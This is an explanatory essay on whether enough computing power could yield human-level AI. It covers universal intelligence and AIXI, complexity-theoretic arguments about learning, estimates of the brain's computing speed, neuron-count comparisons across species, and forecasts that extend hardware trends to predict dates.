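Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. The environment, μ, is a similar rule for observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The sum, Σ, runs over every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The coin game would qualify if the prizes shrank from round to round. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The result, Υ, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

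Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

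Deep Blue's score is very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well after each observation scores higher, since nearly every environment has some regularity the table can exploit. This program needs hardly any computing power, whereas Deep Blue was a supercomputer.

The weights are the most questionable part of the formula. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes relating intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the mathematics. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language alters K by at most the length of a program that translates between the two languages, which should be small for any reasonable language. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a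 20-bit translator could change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

We also can't tell from the formula how high humans would score. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses.

### AIXI, the perfect agent that no computer can run

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score. On every turn, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, giving more weight to simpler ones. It calculates the expected reward of each possible course of action and takes the first step of the best one. AIXI starts with no knowledge of chess, physics or language, yet Hutter argues that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

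AIXI does not show that a general learner can be built, because no computer can run it. Calculating K for an environment requires finding the shortest program that describes it. To do that, one must know which of the shorter programs would eventually produce the right output and which would run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can determine this. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) gives another reason. If a computer could run AIXI, an environment could run a copy of it to compute each prediction in advance, then produce a different result. But AIXI eventually learns to predict the consequences of its own actions in any computable environment, so the assumption leads to a contradiction.

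Hutter therefore designed a version called AIXI*tl*, which a computer could run in principle. It considers every program up to *l* bits long and runs each one for up to *t* steps per turn. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXI*tl* ignores any program that lacks a proof, of limited length, that it never overestimates its reward, and then takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that AIXI*tl* is at least as intelligent as any program within these limits. If some program within them could outperform people and had the required proof, AIXI*tl* could outperform people too.

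But each turn takes time proportional to *t* × 2ˡ. For programs of up to 300 bits, about as long as a line of 38 characters, 2ˡ is roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The weights of a large language model take up hundreds of billions of bits. Searching for the proofs would normally take even longer than running the programs.

AIXI*tl* is the clearest case in which enough computing power would produce general intelligence, if a suitable program exists. But it gives no reason to think that people could build a computer powerful enough. Hutter says he has reduced the problem of AI to "(mere) computational questions", but anyone proposing a computing threshold has to answer those questions.

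He designed his theory to separate how much experience an agent needs from how much computing it needs. AIXI could learn to break RSA, a common form of encryption, from very little data, because a short program can do it by finding the prime factors of a public key. For keys of realistic size, that program would take impractically long on an ordinary computer.

### Why every learner needs assumptions

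A learner with limited computing power cannot consider every possibility, so it has to favour some over others. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, show that no set of preferences is best in every possible world.

Suppose a learner has to sort eight objects into two classes. There are 2⁸, or 256, ways to do this. After the learner has seen the right answer for seven objects, two of the 256 remain possible, and they differ only in where they put the eighth. If all 256 were equally likely at the start, these two are equally likely now, so no method can predict the eighth answer better than a coin toss.

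The usual reply is that our world is not a random draw from all possible worlds. In a typical random world, two nearly identical photographs of the same cat would have unrelated labels. Guerzhoy (2024) emphasises in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that real images and behaviour have a great deal of structure. Records of chess games, for example, follow the rules of chess. A learner can exploit this structure if it has a suitable inductive bias, meaning a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others. Convolutional networks are easy to train on photographs because they look for the same small patterns in every part of an image.

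This reply is convincing. The theorems rule out a learner that does well in every conceivable world, but nobody needs one. Even AIXI is biased towards simplicity.

They do, however, give a reason to doubt that computing power can make up for a poor choice of method. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), which compares specialised models with general-purpose ones, points out that language models also have biases, which come from their architecture, their training data and the way they divide up text. Researchers have to test whether these biases suit a particular problem. For some kinds of structure, making a model larger does not remove the extra difficulty of learning unless developers also supply the structure through the model's design or its data.

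### How much structure a brain starts with

Hutter gives a practical reason for building some knowledge into a learner. A robot that learns everything from experience may work perfectly until its battery runs out, and then it is too late to learn about recharging. Animals avoid this problem through reflexes, innate behaviour and, in many species, a protected childhood. He also says evolution may have stored so much useful information in our genes that no one could derive an efficient intelligence from a simple definition.

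Bostrom thought the human cortex needed much less inherited detail than that. Part of his evidence was an experiment published in 1988 by Mriganka Sur and colleagues. They operated on newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and cells in the auditory cortex became sensitive to visual features.

In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur reported testing whether ferrets could see with this rewired cortex. They rewired one side of each animal's brain and taught the ferrets to go to one spout after a sound and another after a light that the normal side could detect. When the researchers showed lights that only the rewired side could detect, the ferrets tended to go to the light spout. The animals could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones with the rewired side, though their vision was less sharp than normal.

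Bostrom pointed to similar flexibility in people. In 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the visual cortex of people blind from an early age, who then made more mistakes in reading Braille. The same pulses did not impair touch in sighted people. Bostrom added that when a young child's cortex is damaged, even over a large area, other areas can often take over the lost functions. The cortex also has much the same layers, cells and circuits throughout. He inferred that it starts out as a fairly general learning mechanism and that the brain may use as few as two or three learning rules.

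But the brain is not a blank slate, as Bostrom acknowledged. People who lose the hippocampus, an older structure beneath the cortex, can no longer learn new facts, and no other region takes over. Newborn babies turn towards face-like patterns within hours of birth. In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), the neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer reexamined classic studies of plasticity, including the ferret experiments. They argued that the brain adapts the abilities a region already has rather than giving it entirely new ones. On their view, the ferrets' auditory cortex could process visual signals because visual and auditory processing have a lot in common.

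The uniformity of the cortex is also weaker evidence than it seems. Bostrom stressed that the cortex is similar across species as well as across regions, but if a ferret has much the same circuits as a person, those circuits alone cannot explain why people can learn algebra. He argued that the difference between people and other animals is fairly simple because the human line had little time to evolve specialised content, but nobody has identified that difference.

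The experiments do make it plausible that one learning mechanism can serve several senses, which is encouraging for engineers.

### The claim that learning to be human-like is intractable

A much more pessimistic argument comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thought may be a form of computation, but argue that no one could create a human-like machine by training it on examples of human behaviour, because the computing required would be astronomical.

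They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she likes and use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Each example pairs a situation, written as a string of *n* bits, with something a person might do in it. She is allowed to fail sometimes, but her task is to find a program, within a fixed size limit, that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would.

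A problem is tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. If the time grows as *n*³, then a situation of 100 bits takes about a million steps. If it grows as 2ⁿ, the same situation takes about 10³⁰ steps, and every further bit doubles the number. The proof that Dr Ingenia's task is intractable runs as follows:

1. In a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, someone receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does appreciably better than chance. The task is to find out which.
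2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable.
3. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast method for learning human-like behaviour. Give it the strings as if they were situations and the labels as if they were behaviours.
4. Test the program it produces on new strings, repeating the procedure to make errors unlikely. If the program beats chance, a perfect predictor exists. If it does not, there is none.
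5. Dr Ingenia's method would then solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that is impossible, she cannot have such a method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human-like only until someone tests it rigorously. They apply this to broad abilities such as language and reasoning as well as to the whole mind. They argue that dividing the mind into parts would not help, because if engineers could quickly learn each part and combine the parts, they would have a quick way to learn the whole.

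Guerzhoy locates the mistake in step 3. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a computer can sample quickly, including sources that have nothing to do with people. A method that learns human behaviour very well might fail on those. The proof therefore applies only to a method that could learn from every such source. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy writes that the proof does establish, under standard assumptions, that some data are easy to generate but infeasible to learn from. Computer scientists have known this since the 1980s.

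He demonstrates the problem by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, but a neural network did so in 2012. The same reasoning would also imply that learning to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than a certain level is infeasible, when it is trivial.

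Van Rooij and colleagues' result does not set a minimum difficulty for the task real engineers face. They describe it as a lower bound because, they say, Dr Ingenia has every advantage and real engineers have a harder job. They did make her task easier in several ways, but they also made it harder by requiring her method to work on data of any kind.

A defender could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour includes the hard cases, because people with pen and paper can carry out procedures, including encryption, whose results are infeasible to predict from examples. Guerzhoy answers that the data might include the intermediate steps, which would make the procedure easier to learn. If the procedure uses a secret random key that is not in the data, no learner could predict the output, but that is a poor test of whether a machine can be human-like. He grants that no one has proved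 the real task tractable either.

His criticism seems decisive against the proof as it stands. The proof is also about imitating people, which is different from being as competent as they are. A chess program that plays far better than any person, in a style no person would use, fails a test of human-likeness. So even a sound proof about imitation would not rule out a machine that matched people's abilities by other means.

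Guerzhoy also makes a less persuasive argument from evolution. He reasons that if no physical process could tractably produce creatures with human-level language, then our existence is an enormous fluke, unless P = NP. (P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most experts doubt.) But evolution did not work by learning from records of human behaviour, so van Rooij and colleagues could accept that it succeeded and still deny that Dr Ingenia can.

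### Worst cases and ordinary ones

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, addresses a broader belief that complexity theory severely limits machine intelligence. Results in that theory usually concern solving the worst case, finding an exact answer, or scaling to indefinitely large problems, which practical work seldom requires.

The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard example of a hard problem. All known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case, but researchers have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible. People can also make a problem easier by changing it, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor for a robot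 that navigates badly.

Van Rooij and colleagues already allow Dr Ingenia to use randomness and settle for a rough approximation, so those workarounds don't answer their argument. Only specialisation does, because a method can exploit the structure of the data it will actually be used on. Guerzhoy's reply also relies on this point.

Scott Aaronson, quoted in Gwern's essay, argues that if P ≠ NP, the limit this sets on computers plausibly applies to brains as much. To surpass people, machines would only need better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us, not an efficient way to solve every hard problem.

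### What current models add

Guerzhoy's survey of sceptical arguments about language models found that surprisingly many amount to the claim that models cannot learn human-level language from a feasible amount of data. The record of general-purpose models is directly relevant to this claim. By 2026 developers used the same basic method, pretraining followed by reinforcement learning, to produce single models that converse, translate, write software and help to prove open conjectures. Much of what these models can do comes from training, whereas Deep Blue's engineers had to build chess knowledge into it.

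Infinite Faculty's *What cognitive science can learn from AI* argues that larger and richer experience can fundamentally change how a system learns and generalises. If so, a small network's failure on a toy problem is weak evidence about a large network trained on many tasks.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) attributes much of the apparent progress to flawed tests, training data that contain the test questions, and developers who optimise for high scores. These are serious objections to many test results, but they cannot explain the proofs of 2026, which were new and so could not have been in the training data. Outside mathematics, though, models have less to learn from when feedback is slow or ambiguous, as in running a company or raising a child.

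Current models also learn far less efficiently than people. A child hears something like a hundred million words by adolescence, while developers train large models on trillions, at least ten thousand times as many. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the child also has sight, touch and whatever evolution provided. Still, it suggests that much better learning methods are possible.

Models also have trouble retaining what they learn on the job. A model can pick up the rules of an invented game from a description and play it at once, but its weights normally stay fixed while it works. It starts the next session without what it learned unless software saves notes or developers retrain it. An employee who had to reread a notebook every morning could do much useful work, but would struggle to build the skill that comes from years of practice.

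A more general learner may also need a larger model to perform as well. *The Illusion of Replacement* cites work in which models with the relevant structure built in matched the performance of others while using substantially fewer parameters. Better built-in assumptions can thus partly substitute for model size.

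## How much computing the brain does

Deriving a computing threshold from the brain requires knowing how much computing the brain does. Brains have no clock speed, so researchers estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do the same work. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, lists estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations per second, so the highest is ten thousand trillion times the lowest.

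The most detailed study is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), for which Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts on behalf of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It covers four methods of estimating the computing power needed. One scales up from a program that can already do the job of one part of the brain, and another adds up the signals that neurons exchange. The other two start from the brain's energy supply and its capacity for communication.

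### Scaling up from a part of the brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each reporting differences of brightness in one patch of the image, which reveal edges and movement. Moravec reckoned that the retina handles about ten of these million-point images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take:

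1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

Both parts of this calculation are open to question. Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina can, for example, anticipate motion and adapt to different lighting. Carlsmith's summary of his study, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), puts neural networks that predict the retina's output at roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. The scaling factor is just as uncertain. Moravec gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neurons would multiply the retina's figure by only 1,000. Carlsmith found factors from 10³ to 10⁶, depending on whether one compares neurons, synapses, volume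 or energy use. With these factors, Moravec's figure for the retina gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, and the neural networks give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

Moravec checked his answer against Deep Blue, whose special chips did the chess work of a computer running 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, so the near equality of Kasparov and Deep Blue seemed to support the estimate. But the comparison depends heavily on how Deep Blue played. In 2009 a program called Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires on a mobile phone, examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, compared with about 200 million for Deep Blue. A comparison with the phone would have made a champion's brain seem far less powerful.

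Carlsmith also tried scaling up from the visual cortex. The program EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP to sort a picture into one of a thousand categories, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. He then had to guess how much of the brain does this job and how much more computing a program would need to do it as well as a person. His middle case assumes 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain and a hundred times more computing, which gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Other guesses gave answers from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He calls all these guesses "very made-up", and they account for most of the spread.

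### Adding up the signals

Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses, called spikes. A spike travels down a fibre to junctions called synapses, where it makes other neurons more or less likely to fire. Bostrom obtained the upper end of his range, 10¹⁷ operations per second, by multiplying four numbers:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

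He rounded the result down and counted each bit as one operation. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise. If so, a program could replace each group with something simpler. Moravec's estimate already assumed this. It allows 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec considered probably too few to simulate a real neuron but enough for efficient programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons.

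The 100 signals per second is the most doubtful of Bostrom's four numbers. Carlsmith thinks the average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. Bostrom's product falls to 2.5 × 10¹⁵ at one signal per second, and to 2.5 × 10¹⁴ at one every ten seconds, which is close to Moravec's answer.

Carlsmith's preferred method is a more careful version of the same calculation. He starts with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and multiplies by his firing rates to get 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses each second. A simple model needs about 1 FLOP to calculate the effect of each arrival, and he allows up to 100 in case that model leaves something out. The total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He gets the same range by allowing each neuron between 100 and a million FLOP/s to determine whether it fires.

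A brain also learns, mainly by changing the strength of its synapses. Many of these changes are slow compared with spikes, and Carlsmith expects the same budget to cover them. Brains also signal through chemicals that spread through the tissue, electric fields, and cells other than neurons. He accepts that these may matter to what a brain can do, but doubts that they would add much to the total because they are slower, less precise or less common than spikes. Some of the experts he consulted disagreed.

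### Energy and communication

Another approach is to derive an upper limit from physics. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Every FLOP in an ordinary computer erases at least one bit. An ideal computer running on 20 watts could therefore perform at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or about 10²¹ if each FLOP erased eight bits.

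This limit is for ordinary computers and may not apply to the brain. In theory, a machine can run very long computations while erasing almost no information, and nobody has shown that the brain's operations resemble FLOP. Carlsmith still thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more computing power than this limit, partly because several experts were confident that it would take far less.

Computers also have to move information around, and large ones spend much of their time waiting for it to arrive. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore compares brains and computers by traversed edges per second (TEPS). In the standard test, a computer searches a huge random network of points and connecting lines, called edges, and its score is the number of edges it follows each second. A brain can't take the test, but a spike crossing a synapse is roughly like a message following an edge:

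1.8–3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1–2 spikes per second = 0.18–6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

The top computer on this test in late 2014, an American supercomputer called Sequoia, scored 0.23 × 10¹⁴, just inside the range estimated for brains. The brain estimate leaves out communication within neurons and assumes that a spike carries about as much information as one step along an edge.

AI Impacts also converts its TEPS estimate into FLOP/s. A small sample of supercomputers performed between 500 and 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS, so a brain with the same ratio would perform about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But nobody has shown that the brain has this ratio. The conversion allows more than 500 calculations for every spike that reaches a synapse, whereas Carlsmith allowed at most 100.

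The TEPS estimate begins by multiplying synapses by firing rate, as Bostrom and Carlsmith did, so all three estimates are too high if the brain has fewer synapses than people think. This makes the TEPS measure less independent of estimates based on computation than it looks, though AI Impacts values it partly for its relative independence. The computer scientist Paul Christiano also compared communication capacities, but he compared the brain with a single graphics chip. He found the brain's capacity similar to or lower than the chip's, which would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less.

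### How much detail matters

The largest disagreements concern how much of the brain's biology a computer would have to reproduce. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a brain would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s as a network of spiking neurons, 10²² if the simulation included the cells' electrical behaviour, and 10²⁵ if it also included their chemistry. Carlsmith notes that imitating each neuron with its own deep neural network could take 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain, based on one such model.

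Dividing each estimate by 10¹¹ neurons shows how differently these approaches treat a single cell:

| What the computer reproduces | Operations per second, whole brain | Operations per second, each neuron |
|---|---|---|
| The work of thousand-neuron groups (Moravec) | 10¹⁴ | 10³ |
| Signals crossing synapses (Bostrom) | 10¹⁷ | 10⁶ |
| A network of spiking neurons (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10¹⁸ | 10⁷ |
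| Each neuron, imitated by a deep network (Carlsmith) | 10²¹ | 10¹⁰ |
| The electrical behaviour of cells (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10²² | 10¹¹ |
| The chemistry of cells (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁴ |

At the most detailed level, a single neuron gets as much computing as Moravec thought enough for the whole brain.

A more detailed simulation of the brain may be more faithful without being any more competent. Computer chips give some idea of how much counting physical detail can overstate computing power. The Nvidia A100 has about 54 billion transistors, and its clock ticks about 1.4 billion times a second. Counting one operation per transistor per tick would give nearly 8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, some 240,000 times the 312 trillion calculations the chip actually performs each second. Carlsmith lists errors of this kind among the reasons the brain's true figure might be lower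 than his range.

We can make that correction for a chip because we know what its transistors are for. Neuroscientists mostly don't know what task a given brain circuit performs, so they can't tell which details of its cells are incidental. Better recordings might not be enough. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe and alter everything. The methods revealed interesting patterns but not how the processor handled information.

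The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Models have since reproduced some specific behaviours, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues), but which biological details a faithful emulation needs is still a central open question. Progress may be slow because the models are too simple, but the reason could equally be a lack of data, since a wiring map doesn't show how strongly each connection acts.

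Because the evidence is so limited, two well-informed people can reach estimates a million times apart depending on where they put the burden of proof. Carlsmith noticed that some experts trust simple models until someone shows that they leave out something important, while others assume that all the brain's complexity matters until shown otherwise.

### What "enough" means

In Carlsmith's judgement, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He warns that the science is "very far from settled" and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

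"Enough" here means that some program running at that speed could match a brain, whether or not anyone ever writes it. Four of Nvidia's A100 chips, released in 2020, have a combined peak speed above 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If Carlsmith's best guess is right, a small server of that year was already fast enough and lacked only the program, though he says the right software "may be very hard to create".

Training such a program would take far more computing than running it. One image classifier, ResNet-152, used about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture and about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. An estimate of the brain's speed is therefore only a starting point for estimating how much computing it would take to train a comparable machine. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra was already using his analysis to investigate that question.

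Carlsmith's figures estimate how much computing would be enough to do what the brain does, but they do not set a minimum. He compares his task to working out how many bricks it takes to bridge a river when there is only one bridge to study, which stands for the brain. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better architect might need far fewer. If it is made of steel, one can estimate how many bricks would do the same job, but there is no clear answer to how many bricks the steel is "equivalent" to.

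Even the right program running at the right speed would need enough memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, or 100 terabytes. The larger version of the A100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing this much would take 1,250 chips, although four are fast enough. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the connections between chips are the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains, whereas Bostrom had expected speed to be the harder requirement. Carlsmith assumes in his figures that memory and connections are both sufficient.

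### Recent estimates and the case for much less

Work published since 2025 has not narrowed the range. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, with a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and describes the figure as a convention rather than a claim that this much computing would reproduce a mind. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and multiplies it by ten to a hundred, on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. Its estimate for the hardest tasks is 10²⁴ FLOP a year, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, with an uncertainty of a hundredfold in either direction.

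*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a much higher figure, 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, based on a model in which the brain stores 7.5 exabytes, 75,000 times the memory Moravec estimated. Nobody has measured the brain's computing directly, so all these numbers depend on how one chooses to describe the brain.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects the requirement to be far lower. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that a single consumer gaming chip could run a human-level AI at human speed, and could even train one from scratch. He doesn't expect today's language models to reach human level. He thinks the human cortex uses a fairly simple learning method that nobody has discovered, and his evidence is that the brain's design has to fit into a small genome. On this view, today's AI needs large data centres because its learning method is poor.

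Byrnes had earlier called 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card runs at roughly that speed. A critic commenting on *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* objected that the card reaches this speed only when it multiplies dense grids of numbers. Most possible connections between neurons don't exist, so a grid representing the brain would be mostly zeros, and the card would spend most of its operations multiplying by zero. The critic put the real requirement at about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Fetching synapse strengths from memory fast enough would alone take about a hundred cards.

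Another commenter, a computer engineer, reached a similar figure by counting one operation for every signal at every synapse. Byrnes replied that a programmer would have no reason to copy the brain neuron by neuron, because neurons are very slow and the brain's layout has to work around limits that chips don't have.

Both commenters seem right about a program that copies the brain's wiring, and Byrnes is right that a program need not do so. Better methods have saved enormous amounts of computing before, as with the chess program on the phone. But the further a program departs from the brain, the less we can infer from the brain about how much computing the program needs. Byrnes's figure depends on a method that nobody has found, so it is a reason to take low requirements seriously but weak evidence for the specific figure of one gaming chip.

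### Whether more brain means more intelligence

An African elephant's brain has more neurons than a human's, so elephants should be more intelligent than people if computing power, measured by neuron count, determined intelligence. In 2014 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the roughly 86 billion in a human brain. Nearly 98 per cent of the elephant's neurons were in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. Its cerebral cortex, which is heavily involved in perception and planning, had only 5.6 billion, compared with roughly 16 billion in a person's.

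People have more neurons in the cortex than elephants do, but not more than every animal. In 2014, Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the largest part of the cortex. Similar methods give about 20 billion for people. Pilot whales live in complex societies and are hard to test, so we may underestimate their abilities. Still, nothing known about them suggests that they surpass us in the range of intellectual work that defines human-level AI.

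Crows and their relatives are surprisingly capable for the size of their brains, and their neuron counts help to explain why. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues reported in 2016 that a raven's brain weighs about 14 grams but has some 1.2 billion neurons in the region that corresponds to the cortex. A capuchin monkey has about as many in a brain nearly four times as heavy. This suggests that the number of neurons is a better guide to ability than brain weight. But in 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath found that ravens planned for tool use and bartering about as well as great apes, which have several times as many cortical neurons.

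Neurons may be the wrong thing to count. Estimates of the brain's computing depend on synapses and firing rates, and most neurons in an elephant's cerebellum are tiny cells that receive only a handful of connections each. A full count of signals might rank humans first, but nobody has made one for whales or elephants. Choosing the measure because it ranks humans first would also make the test worthless.

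Comparisons among people avoid some of these difficulties, because everyone's brain has much the same design. A 2015 meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined results from about 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* describes a later reanalysis that found a correlation of 0.31 among healthy adults, rising to 0.39 in studies with better tests. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest meta-analysis, which covered more than 26,000 people. It also found a positive correlation, though the size of the correlation depends on how researchers combine the studies.

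*Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a correlation of 0.276 between brain volume and intelligence scores in a single sample of 18,426 people from UK Biobank, a British health study. Brain volume would then account for about 8 per cent of the variation in scores. If both follow a bell curve, the larger-brained of two people picked at random would score higher about 59 times in 100. Men's brains are substantially larger than women's on average, but the sexes differ very little or not at all in average intelligence. Differences in structure and connections probably make up for the difference in size.

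These results don't show that a large increase in computing power would have little effect. Adult human brains differ in volume by tens of per cent, while one computer can be a million times faster than another, and a relation that is weak over a narrow range may be strong over a wide one. Brains vary far more between species, but organisation matters enough that the animal with the most neurons, the elephant, is not the most intelligent. A machine's organisation may differ from a human brain's far more than an elephant brain's does, so matching the human brain's operations per second is poor evidence that a machine has matched its intelligence.

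## Forecasts that turned computing power into dates

Forecasters have nevertheless used estimates of the brain's speed to predict when machines will be as intelligent as people. Computers have become faster at a fairly steady rate for decades, so a forecaster can extend that trend to find the year when they will match the brain's estimated speed.

### Counting the doublings

The method needs a target speed, the speed of today's best machine and the time computers take to double in speed. Dividing the target speed by today's speed shows how many times faster machines have to become. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio is the number of doublings needed, and multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the time until machines reach the target.

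In December 1997, when Bostrom made this calculation, the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. For the two ends of his estimate of the brain's speed, the sums are:

10¹⁴ ÷ (1.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 67 ≈ 2⁶

10¹⁷ ÷ (1.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 67,000 ≈ 2¹⁶

Bostrom used Moore's law to put the doubling time of computing power at 12 to 18 months. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, had noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and people later applied his name to the growth of computing power in general. At Bostrom's rates, six doublings take six to nine years and sixteen take 16 to 24, so machines should reach the lower speed between 2004 and 2007 and the higher one between 2014 and 2022. Bostrom printed slightly later dates, 2004 to 2008 and 2015 to 2024.

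The method is appealing partly because it tolerates large errors. Bostrom's two figures for the brain's computing power differ by a factor of a thousand, but computers make up that difference in ten doublings, which take 10 to 15 years. A forecaster who knows very little about the brain can therefore still narrow the date to within a decade or two.

For the software, Bostrom expected that in about fifteen years, by 2012, neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them, though he called this a "wild guess". He also thought AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer than the owners of the best supercomputers for machines of the same speed. His paper made a case for superhuman AI in the first third of this century. In 2008 he explained that he had meant only that there was a case, and he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less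 than 50 per cent.

### What happened when the hardware arrived

The hardware arrived on time. In October 2005 Bostrom added a postscript reporting that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, well above his lower figure. He also wrote that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general artificial intelligence.

Computers passed the higher figure in June 2018, when the American supercomputer Summit ran the standard speed test at 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Speeds had doubled about sixteen times in twenty and a half years, or once every fifteen months, which is in the middle of Bostrom's range. The more important event for AI that month was OpenAI's publication of the first of its GPT models, the forerunners of ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained the model for about a month on eight graphics chips, which had only a tiny fraction of Summit's power.

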